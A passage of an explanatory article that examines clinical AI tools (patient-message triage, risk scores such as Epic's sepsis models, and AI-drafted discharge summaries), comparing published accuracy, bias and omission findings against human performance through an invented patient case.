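Results may be better elsewhere. The researchers did not train the language models on this clinic network's messages, and newer models are now available. The patients were also unusual, averaging about four emergency visits a year each. Still, the study shows that strong results on tidy examples may not carry over to real messages. When given similar labelled messages as a guide, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both caught all 27 hazards in scenarios that physicians had written, but only 26% and 22% of the hazards in real messages. Real patients used simpler language and far more colloquialisms than the physicians had written for them.

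### Compared with an unsorted inbox

Urgent messages also wait in inboxes that no software triages. Apathy and colleagues interviewed 11 primary care clinicians at MedStar Health and watched them work through their inboxes. Staff could put a critical item in a priority section, which most of the clinicians looked at first, but patients could not send messages there themselves. Six clinicians did not prioritise the rest of the inbox. They had to deal with every message eventually and had no time to survey them all first, so they typically worked through them from one end. A clinician working this way would reach Mrs Dunn's message in list order, whatever it contained.

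A rough calculation shows when sorting would leave urgent patients better off on average. Let *s* be the software's sensitivity and *R* the number of hours a message waits in the routine queue. Borrowing the Southern California figures, suppose that a flagged message waits 5 hours and that every message waited 22 hours before the clinic had the software. The average wait for an urgent message is now:

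5*s* + *R*(1 − *s*)

At 90% sensitivity, sorting keeps the average wait for urgent messages below 22 hours until the routine queue takes 175 hours, more than a week. At 32% sensitivity, sorting stops helping once the routine queue takes more than about 30 hours.

The case for triage software therefore depends heavily on what happens to the messages it doesn't flag. If staff keep reading the routine queue as promptly as before, an urgent message the software misses should wait only slightly longer than it would without the software, because in the invented clinic fewer than one message in ten moves ahead. The greater danger is that staff come to regard the routine queue as safe and leave it until the next day. The clinic's average delay can then fall while patients like Mrs Dunn wait longer than they would have in an unsorted inbox. When a message may describe a bleed, I would not accept a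 good average as sufficient evidence for the software.

### Compared with human triage

Many practices have people sort their messages. *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race* notes that most have a central pool, where triage nurses either answer a message or forward it. These nurses are the fairest comparison for the software, but their sorting has problems too.

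*Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.5 million messages sent to primary care teams at Mass General Brigham in 2021. Staff there usually screened messages first. The teams replied within one business day to 68.5% of message threads from White patients, 65.7% from Black patients and 63.9% from Hispanic patients. Replies within one business day were also less common for patients who preferred Spanish than for those who preferred English, and for patients with both Medicare and Medicaid than for those with commercial insurance.

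When the researchers compared similar patients who wrote to the same clinic at similar times, the gaps for Black and Hispanic patients shrank to about 1.1 percentage points each. Much of the original difference therefore seems to come from where patients live, which clinic they use and when they write. Unequal treatment by individual staff is less likely to explain most of it, although patients at slow clinics still wait longer.

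In a later study of 3.6 million messages at the same health system, care teams answered 77.5% of threads, but the clinician the patient had written to answered only 32.0% (Medical Economics, *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees*, 2026). That clinician replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with the clinician's name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. The clinician also replied to about half of messages of at least 200 words, but only 21% of those of 25 words or fewer.

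Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor* reports that Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply from the clinician they wrote to. Writing style accounted for 48% of that gap, and the subject of the message for about 6%. The study can't prove that style caused the difference, and a reply from a nurse is often what a patient needs. Still, the article describes nurses and medical assistants making quick judgements under pressure, and it would be surprising if a polite, detailed message had no advantage.

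Developers could in principle build software that ignores greetings, but if they train it on past decisions by triage staff, it may reproduce the staff's preferences, as the researchers warn. Kaiser's approach of having nurses annotate messages specifically for training may reduce this risk, since those nurses aren't also trying to clear a queue. Software may also handle the same patients' messages poorly for unrelated reasons. The Medicaid messages that the language models handled badly averaged 28 words, close to the length least likely to get a reply from the intended clinician at Mass General Brigham.

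Neither of the Mass General Brigham studies measured how many urgent messages the staff overlooked, so GPT-5.5's 32% sensitivity can't be compared with a human figure. The consequences of a miss differ, though. A triage nurse who underestimates a message has at least read it, and a colleague might react differently to the same words. Software that fails to recognise "my stools have turned dark" as urgent will probably fail for every patient who writes it, in every clinic that uses the same model. Its developers could correct the error everywhere at once, but only after someone found one of those messages in the routine queue.

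## Risk scores: a number whose inputs are out of sight

A risk score is harder to check than a message's triage label. A nurse who opens a misrouted message can see from the patient's own words that the label was wrong. A risk score combines dozens or even thousands of facts from the record into one number, and checking it would mean finding each fact and repeating the calculation.

### From record to number

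Many risk models, including the first version of Epic's sepsis model, are logistic regressions. The software turns each fact into a number, multiplies it by a weight that the developers estimated from past patients, and adds up the results. The total, *z*, can be any size, so a last step converts it to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

Suppose Mrs Dunn's hospital uses a tiny model of this kind to estimate the risk of an unplanned return within 30 days. The weights here are invented:

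*z* = −2.6 + 0.02 × (age − 60) + 0.4 × (admissions in the past year) + 0.3 × (13 − haemoglobin)

Haemoglobin is in grams per decilitre, and 13 is the average among the patients in the training data. Mrs Dunn is 68 and has had one admission, so *z* is −2.04 before haemoglobin comes into it. The laboratory near her home measured 8.5. What the model makes of her depends on what reaches it:

| Haemoglobin value the model receives | Added to *z* | Risk |
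|---|---|---|
| 8.5, the new result | 1.35 | 33% |
| 12.4, the hospital's last value, carried forward | 0.18 | 13% |
| 13.0, the average, filled in because nothing arrived | 0 | 12% |
| 5.8, from another test that somebody matched to this input | 2.16 | 53% |

(The other test is glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-term blood sugar with a confusingly similar name. A result of 5.8% is unremarkable.)

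Mrs Dunn's score is 12%. That is the right score for a 68-year-old with one admission and an average haemoglobin, and the hospital probably has plenty of those patients. The care manager can't tell from the score alone that Mrs Dunn isn't one of them.

In a model with thousands of inputs, one lost value usually matters less, but some inputs matter a great deal. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count, a routine test that includes haemoglobin, because those scores varied too much in its own tests. Under a rule like this, a missing input can leave the score blank. A care manager who saw a blank beside Mrs Dunn's name would at least have a reason to ask why.

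### Two pipelines at Michigan

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan measured how much the route that data takes can affect a real risk score. They tested a logistic regression model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals and causes severe diarrhoea. For each day of a patient's stay, the model used 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, including medicines, test results and locations in the hospital.

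Developers usually build and test such models on data from a research warehouse, a database that holds copies of the working record. At Michigan, data took between a day and a week to reach the warehouse. That was too slow for a daily score, so the team built a separate pipeline to fetch current medicines, vital signs and locations with a delay of less than eight hours.

From July 2020 to June 2021, they ran the model on live data for 26,864 hospital stays without showing clinicians the scores. They compared its performance with the previous year's, measured on 25,341 stays from the warehouse. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.778 to 0.767, which means the model ranked about one more pair of patients in a hundred the wrong way round. The confidence interval for the difference (−0.033 to 0.056) included zero. The Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.189. This score is the average squared difference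 between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better.

The researchers call the model's calibration "fair", which seems generous. Only 0.7% of the stays in the live test involved an infection, so giving every patient a risk of 0.7% would produce a Brier score of about 0.007. The team used each patient's highest daily score, which partly explains the calibration result. As with the sepsis model, the scores could still help staff decide whom to look at first, but they aren't reliable as probabilities.

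A year had passed between the two tests, and the pandemic had changed who was in hospital and where they stayed. To separate the effect of time from that of the pipeline, the team later extracted the 2020–21 stays again, this time from the warehouse:

| | 2019–20, warehouse | 2020–21, warehouse | 2020–21, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

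With the same pipeline in both years, ranking improved by 0.005. With the same patients but different pipelines, ranking was 0.016 worse on the live data. The researchers call this second effect infrastructure shift, meaning a difference in performance that comes from how software extracts and transforms the data rather than from changes in patients or care. They attribute the performance gap mainly to infrastructure shift. This is right for ranking, although the effect was not statistically significant, but wrong for the Brier score, where the change of year accounts for about 0.023 of the increase and the pipeline for only 0.003.

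Some of the warehouse's advantage came from information added or corrected later. Flags that mark a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result itself, and staff change the start and end dates of medicines as plans change. The warehouse holds the updated records, which no live system could have had in time, so a developer who tests only on warehouse data will tend to overestimate how well the score will perform in live use.

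Other differences were plain faults. Both pipelines received the same location information from the record system but coded it inconsistently. Differences in medication history worsened the ranking most. Replacing the live medication-history inputs with the warehouse version raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in data from the first half of the study. Over the whole year, 77% of the inputs differed between the pipelines on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

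This hardly mattered for most patients, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9. But in 46 stays the scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of those stays, the patient had been in hospital during a long run of days when the live pipeline failed. Forty-six stays among 26,864 barely affect an AUROC, so a hospital could correctly conclude from the study's headline result that the live model works about as well as expected, and still have a few patients whose scores are far from what their records would justify.

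The team could fix the location codes by using the same processing code in both pipelines. For medicines, they switched from orders, which doctors often cancel or change, to records of doses given. These records arrive later but change less. A nurse looking at the scores would not have thought of any of this. The researchers found the faults because they could compare two versions of every input.

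### Epic's sepsis model, old and new

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found 0.63. The results differed partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Later studies mostly supported the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three of them and found 0.65. Epic's model for unplanned readmission, the kind of event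 Mrs Dunn's score predicts, came much closer to the company's figure, with 0.70 compared with 0.73.

A more awkward finding came from asking when the sepsis model was right. Clinicians often begin treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, and the first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A score could therefore rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at Michigan and recalculated the model's accuracy with progressively earlier scores:

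| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). Before doctors placed any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Five percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% across all stays in the study.

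Prediction is harder early in a stay, when the record contains less, and this explains some of the fall. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the performance of Epic's model fell further, which fits the researchers' suspicion that it relied on clinicians' own judgement. A high score soon after a doctor orders antibiotics can therefore feel like a second opinion when it may be little more than the doctor's own.

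Epic's second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so the 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues measured at Mass General Brigham looks typical. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. When each site's cutoff was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new model's positive predictive value ranged from 0.13 to 0.26.

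The new model also passed the test that the old one failed. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. When it detected a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians, depending on the site. The first version's poor results therefore don't apply to the new model, although more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

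Three things in the study should still make a clinician careful with the number on the screen.

The cutoff that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those cutoffs, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A nurse who changes hospitals therefore can't assume that a score means the same thing at the new one.

The headline figures also describe a whole hospital stay. The model gets credit if the patient's score crosses the cutoff at any point before sepsis begins, and at Michigan the median patient had 93 scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises reliance on this kind of evaluation, because a clinician acts on one score at one moment. The new model looks weaker when each score is judged separately. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the cutoff came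 within four hours before sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 scores above the cutoff for each one that came within twelve hours before sepsis.

The researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded first-hour scores for patients whose blood count was not back. This removed every patient who developed sepsis within that hour and had no count, which was 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If those cases count as misses, a cutoff that catches 60% of the remaining sepsis cases at Michigan catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there. It was probably obvious on arrival that many of the excluded patients were ill, so the clinical loss may be smaller than these percentages suggest, but they are a large group to leave out of a sensitivity figure.

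The accuracy figures may also be a little too high because the model was already in use. Its alerts could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. The number of sepsis cases didn't rise after the new model went live, which suggests that this effect was small.

### A correct prediction of the wrong thing

Even when a model receives every input correctly and predicts its target accurately, its score can mislead everyone who uses it if the target isn't what they think it is.

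Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that gave people with complex health needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

Cost is a convenient substitute for illness because insurers record it in detail and sicker people generally cost more. But the Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had more difficulty getting to care and trusted it less. A model that predicted cost well would therefore underestimate how sick they were. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients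 3.8. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had had equal access to the programme, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. A doctor who checked a low-scoring patient's complete record, including every diagnosis and bill, would find the score correct, because that patient would probably not cost much the next year. The error appears only when groups of patients are compared on a measure of health that the software did not predict, so a doctor who saw one score at a time could not have found it, even with full access to the data.

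For patients with moderately high scores, the health system sent the patient's own doctor background information from the record and asked whether the programme would help. Among the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness within each band would have produced 26.9%. Human review therefore corrected the score very little, although more correction was possible.

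To fix this, the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted. The new version combined predicted health with predicted cost, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Sepsis scores may have a milder form of the same problem. Developers often train them to predict when a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 definition, a widely used set of criteria for infection with organ damage. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. People who know they are reading about possible sepsis may be quicker to treat it than they would be on a busy ward. Even so, most evaluations would count an alert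 two hours before the official onset as an early success, although many of these clinicians would have considered it too late.

Mrs Dunn's score could have this fault as well as the missing haemoglobin. If her hospital trained its model on returns to that hospital, every past patient who bled at home and went to a different one appears in the training data as someone who did fine.

### When the score and the clinician disagree

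A risk score is useful only when it reflects something the clinician has missed, such as a slow drift in several vital signs that each look normal. A wrongly matched blood test can also produce a score the clinician didn't expect, so an unexpected score may be either useful or faulty.

Without seeing the inputs, a nurse has two simple ways to use the score, and both are bad. If they act on it only when it matches their own view, they will do what they would have done without it. If they always defer to it, they will catch whatever it catches but also act on every data fault and false alarm. To do better, they need some idea of when the score is likely to be right, which the number alone doesn't provide.

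A nurse who sees only a tool's alerts can tell little about how accurate it is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients who all look well to the nurse, 20 are developing sepsis. One tool flags 12 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980. A second tool has no information beyond what the staff already suspect, so it flags about 6% of these patients at random, which comes to one of the 20 and 60 of the rest. Both tools give the nurse 61 alerts about patients who seem fine, but about one in five of the first tool's alerts is right, compared with about one in 60 of the second's.

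An alert from the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave a Michigan clinician almost no information if nobody yet suspected sepsis. An alert at that stage from the second version is worth checking. Both versions show a score from 0 to 100, so only a clinician who has read the studies can know which one to take seriously. Hospitals evaluating a score should therefore ask how accurate it is in patients whose condition clinicians have not yet recognised, which is much more useful to know than its overall accuracy.

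If a hospital knows that one in five surprising alerts is right, clinicians can manage their disagreement with the score. That rate is too low to justify strong treatment for every flagged patient, but it easily justifies a few minutes examining each one at the bedside. The examination also gives the clinician new information, which rereading the score does not.

A surprisingly low score is harder to deal with. Suppose the care manager phones Mrs Dunn, thinks she sounds exhausted, and then sees the 12%. People are often tired after a hospital stay, and the score might be a fair reason to relax. It might also have been calculated with a default value in place of a missing haemoglobin result. But no input to the model records how Mrs Dunn sounds on the phone, and a low score is a poor reason to drop a worry based on something outside the model's inputs. Following this rule would lead to some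 unnecessary blood tests, but that seems better than dismissing the concern of someone who has just spoken to the patient because of a score that may depend on a default value.

### Would more detail on the screen settle it?

Developers often suggest showing more than the number. The heart clinic in Amsterdam, for instance, lists the five inputs that most influenced each patient's prediction. Experiments are needed to learn how clinicians respond to such explanations, but we can work out beforehand which faults the list could reveal.

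A list of the inputs that contributed most to a score could reveal quite a few of the false alarms. If the system had read Mrs Dunn's glycated haemoglobin as her haemoglobin, her score would be 53% and the top item on the list would be "haemoglobin 5.8". That value would alarm any doctor, who would open the laboratory results and find no such haemoglobin measurement. A list might also have exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, because a doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" near the top would know that part of the score came from that order.

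The list fails for Mrs Dunn's actual score because the average haemoglobin adds nothing to *z*. The care manager would instead see her one admission and her age, both correct, and would probably find the 12% more convincing. No list of inputs could have exposed the cost-for-need error either, because a patient's diagnoses and past bills would all have been correct.

A measure of confidence could help more, depending on how the developers calculate it. Kamran and colleagues note that the original Epic model gave only a single number. A probability of 12% can rest on a complete record or on one with half the results missing, so it doesn't measure confidence. If software fills in a missing result with the average and treats it as a measurement, any range it calculates will be too narrow.

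The better method is to calculate the score across the range of plausible values for the missing result. For Mrs Dunn, a haemoglobin of 15 would give a risk of about 7%, and one of 8.5 would give 33%. If the display read "12%, but between 7% and 33% depending on haemoglobin, which is missing", the care manager would know to look for the haemoglobin result, which is already in Mrs Dunn's electronic record.

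This works only if the software detects that something is missing. If it had carried forward the hospital's last value of 12.4, the input would have been filled, the range would have been narrow and the score would have been 13%. A result from the wrong test or the wrong patient would also fill the input without widening the range. The care-management score could have had a very narrow range too, because it predicted cost well.

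## Handoff summaries: the missing fact

Missing facts are hard to spot in a handoff summary because there is no sentence to check against the patient's record. Anyone with the record can check the sentences that are there, which makes a summary look easier to check than a risk score. Omissions are also harder to define than other errors, since a summary is useful only if it leaves out most of the record. The software rightly left out nearly all of the pages of blood pressures, meal orders and routine observations from Mrs Dunn's stay, but it should have kept one line about aspirin.

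### From notes to a draft

Software has to select parts of the record, write a draft from them and, in newer systems, check the draft before a doctor sees it. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes how MedAgentBrief, a tool from Stanford, does this:

1. A language model writes a first draft from two documents, the doctor's admission note and the last daily progress note.
2. The model goes through the other progress notes in date order. It adds the important information from each one and tags every new statement with the note it came from.
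3. The model reviews the summary for unsupported claims, and the tags then become links to the notes.

If this tool had drafted Mrs Dunn's summary, the cardiologist's instruction from her second day could have been added only in step 2. The model might have left it out as unimportant, or added it and then dropped it while revising the draft to account for a later note. If the hospital didn't file the cardiologist's note as a progress note, the model might never have received the note. Step 3 would not have restored the instruction, because it checks whether the notes support the statements already in the summary.

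An older tool, which Epic had built into its record system, compressed the record much more. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. Its models could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the tool summarised the record in stages. GPT-3.5 summarised each eligible note of more than 500 characters. GPT-4 combined those summaries into one for each day, then wrote a "daily delta" describing what had changed since the day before. The final draft drew mainly on the summarised admission note, the first day's summary and the deltas.

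Because of the 500-character cutoff, shorter notes apparently never reached the model. Many short notes contain little of interest, but a cardiologist can write "On anticoagulant now, please stop aspirin" in about 40 characters. A fact from a longer note had to survive four rounds of summarising. If each round kept 95% of the important facts (an invented figure), only about 81% would reach the draft (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Small and colleagues report that the repeated summarising also frequently led to mistakes about the order of events. Newer models can take in far more text, so they no longer need it.

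Sometimes the model never received the missing fact. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, tested summaries from a cancer care app made by their company, Careology. Clinicians from Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London compared the summaries with the patients' data. Some reported dosing errors, and the summaries with reported errors scored only 2 out of 5 for overall quality. The team then discovered that the model had not received the medication information the clinicians expected. The clinicians had noticed a real problem, but a better model would have made the same mistake without that information.

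### The author and the receiver

The clinician who signs a discharge summary (the author) has treated the patient and can check the draft against the record and their own memory of the case. The clinician who takes over (the receiver) also relies on the summary, but often has only the text. The junior doctor who signed Mrs Dunn's summary could have opened the cardiologist's note, while her family doctor could not.

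A clinician's corrections can considerably improve a model's draft. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial with simulated cases, compared documents written by clinicians, by a language model, and by clinicians working with the model. Clinicians working with the model produced the best discharge summaries, averaging 7.8 out of 10. The model alone scored lowest on most measures of quality. A receiver who gets an unedited draft does not get the benefit of those corrections.

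Hospital doctors work in shifts, so some write summaries for patients they don't know well. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) quotes April Liang, a hospital physician who worked on MedAgentBrief. Liang found its drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which Liang had not been fully aware of. It was not central to the stay, but the primary care team needed to know about it. This is a benefit, but a doctor in that position might also fail to notice if a draft left the anaemia out.

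### Stanford's doctors rate their own patients' drafts

Stanford tried MedAgentBrief in a 24-bed hospital unit for ten weeks from August 2025. Each night the software, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted summaries and emailed them to the unit's 11 physicians, who were free to ignore them. It produced 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text in 57% of those discharges.

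The physicians also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They judged that 88 had no potential to cause harm even if nobody edited them, 11 had some potential for mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers' explanation of the omissions, which fell into three groups:

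- Plans for stable long-term conditions that had changed little during the stay.
- Uncertainty about the diagnosis, including other diagnoses the doctors were still considering.
- Details that the draft mentioned without enough emphasis.

The details in the last group were in the draft, so the share with omissions, as this report defines them, may be below 25%. A summariser could easily treat the kinds of details in the other two groups as background. Daily notes tend to focus on what is changing, and a stable condition may get one line on admission and little afterwards. Mrs Dunn's aspirin is similar, because she had taken it for years and it had nothing obvious to do with why she was in hospital.

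According to the researchers, physicians could identify these omissions during review, and the omissions did not alter immediate decisions about care. These physicians were treating the patients and had access to their notes, so the result is reassuring about reviewers in that position but doesn't show that a family doctor could have identified the omissions.

The draft that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk. But a family doctor who received it unedited would probably have assumed that the oral antibiotics were the rest of the treatment, and might have stopped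 them once the infection cleared.

The 100 drafts were not a random sample either. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used and only 12 of the 165 they didn't use. If they tended to discard the worse drafts, the feedback makes the software look better than it was. Physicians also couldn't report omissions they didn't know about, which matters most for patients they had just met.

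Even if none of 100 drafts is severely harmful, the true rate of severe harm could plausibly be as high as about 3%. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. At a rate of 3%, a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year would have about 300 severely harmful drafts, although the true number may well be close to zero.

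The physicians did seem to review the drafts properly. A typical discharge summary still took them nearly eight minutes, while the Taiwanese nurses spent only a minute or two on each handoff draft. The physicians believed each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, apparently because revising a draft felt easier than starting from nothing.

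### Fabrications have fallen faster than omissions

Earlier systems did much worse. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They found fabrications in 42% and omissions in 47%, and only a third of the summaries were free of errors. Most omissions were in the patient's history and physical examination, and most fabrications were in the plan.

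Part of that fabrication rate came from how the researchers prepared the data. Software had removed words from the notes to protect patients' privacy, and in 15 of the fabrications GPT-4 filled in a resulting gap, for instance with "headache". A live record would not have those gaps, but a tool working on one could still invent follow-up appointments, which GPT-4 did 11 times.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) tested the same kind of software on 100 UCSF hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 wrote a summary of each stay from the daily progress notes. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each summary found an average of 2.9 errors per GPT-4 summary and 1.8 per physician summary, according to Practical Reviews.

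Fabrications appeared in 42% of the emergency summaries and 2% of Stanford's newer drafts, while omissions appeared in 47% and 25%. The comparison is rough, because the UCSF reviewers compared the emergency summaries with the original notes, while Stanford's physicians gave feedback during ordinary work. Still, it would make sense for fabrications to fall more than omissions. Developers have added source links and checks for unsupported statements, and both work on text already in the draft. Better models and longer inputs should reduce omissions too, but the model still has to select the facts that matter to a doctor without any information about that doctor.

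### New York residents edit strangers' summaries

Small and colleagues studied what happens when doctors correct draft summaries for patients they have never met. They chose 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had one summary written by the patient's own doctors and another from the layered Epic tool. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes with the patient's record, then three minutes to improve each summary.

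They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. The researchers calculated these figures by counting the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, then dividing by the length of the longer version. This measures editing effort reasonably well but is a poor measure of clinical importance. Changing "stop aspirin" to "start aspirin" takes three character changes, less than 0.2% of an average-length summary.

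The researchers concluded that the AI summaries were of higher quality, which was true in some respects. Eight senior hospital doctors, who also didn't know who had written each summary, compared the edited versions. They rated the AI summaries as more complete but found no significant difference in overall quality.

But more false statements remained in the AI versions after editing. Two senior doctors judged each pair for false statements, which gave 200 ratings. The versions tied in 129 ratings, the doctors' version was better in 52, and the AI version was better in 19. Most of the 52 differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

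Less editing could therefore mean that a draft needed less correction, or that the residents let mistakes through. Both seem to have happened. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) links the remaining errors to automation bias. Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest another possible reason in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, which is that the residents didn't know enough. Ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may be too short to detect subtle errors. The senior doctors had the same time limit, so they may have missed some errors too.

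The 2023 error rates are a poor guide to today's software because Epic's drafts now link facts to the notes and no longer need the layers. But the situation in the experiment is still common, because the doctor who signs a discharge summary has often looked after the patient for only part of the stay.

### Long stays at Stony Brook

A more recent comparison included the people who receive summaries. Spangler (2026) reports in the Newsday article *Study* that Stony Brook University researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to summarise 60 long hospital stays. Physician reviewers preferred the AI summaries to the doctors' 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them.

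The hospital stays lasted 7 to 21 days, according to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*, and the reviewers included hospital and primary care physicians. The primary care physicians found the AI summaries easier to understand and to explain to patients, and more useful for follow-up care.

Software may well have its greatest advantage over doctors on stays like these. After three weeks, the record is too long for a busy doctor to reread, and the patient may have passed between several doctors. A language model can process every note it receives. Mrs Dunn's cardiologist wrote one line early in the stay, and a tired doctor writing the summary from memory at the end could easily have left it out too.

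A receiver can judge whether a summary is clear and well organised, but would probably prefer a clear summary that left out the aspirin to a muddled one that included it, so the 95% is not a measure of safety. The finding about omissions is stronger evidence, because reviewers must know what a summary should contain to count what it omits.

Both versions contained errors, and the researchers found no significant difference in how likely those errors were to cause harm or how severe the harm would be. With 60 stays, the researchers could easily have missed a difference in rare, serious errors. If 5% of one set of summaries and 2% of the other contained such an error, the expected counts would be three and about one.

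### Doctors' summaries also have gaps

Mrs Dunn's omission could have happened without any software, because a receiver who doesn't get an AI-drafted summary will usually get one that a doctor wrote in a hurry. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* examined 90 summaries from three Canadian teaching hospitals in 2009, written by residents in their first two months of training. When assessors compared the summaries with the charts, about one in three had inaccurate information about medicines. Most other items were rarely missing, but 13 of 82 summaries gave no reason for a medication change, and 4 of 82 left out the change itself.

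AI did better than clinicians in the largest recent comparison. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary drafted by GPT-4o mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged them without knowing which were which. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) also reports the reviewers' ratings of potential harm from missing or incorrect information.

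*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a less favourable result from a Dutch hospital. For each of 292 stays, blinded clinicians assessed one summary written by a physician and one generated by software built into the record system. They rated the AI summaries as more concise, about equally correct and less complete. In the study of simulated primary care records, the AI and clinician summaries had almost the same number of inaccuracies.

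| Study | Measure | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, Imperial College London | Ready to sign with at most minor changes | 92% | 70% |
| London, Yesil | Harm score of 3 or higher | 26% | 45% |
| Dutch hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* | Trusted by both reviewers | 85% | 96% |
| UCSF, Practical Reviews | Average errors per summary | 2.9 | 1.8 |
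| Simulated records, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* | Inaccuracies noted by raters | 11 | 12 |

The studies disagree partly because they used different models, and probably also because the doctors differed. The Dutch physicians' summaries had a median score of 5 out of 5 for completeness, which left little room for software to do better. In London, reviewers would have wanted more than minor changes to nearly a third of the clinicians' summaries. A hospital therefore can't tell whether AI drafts would be an improvement without also measuring its own doctors' summaries.

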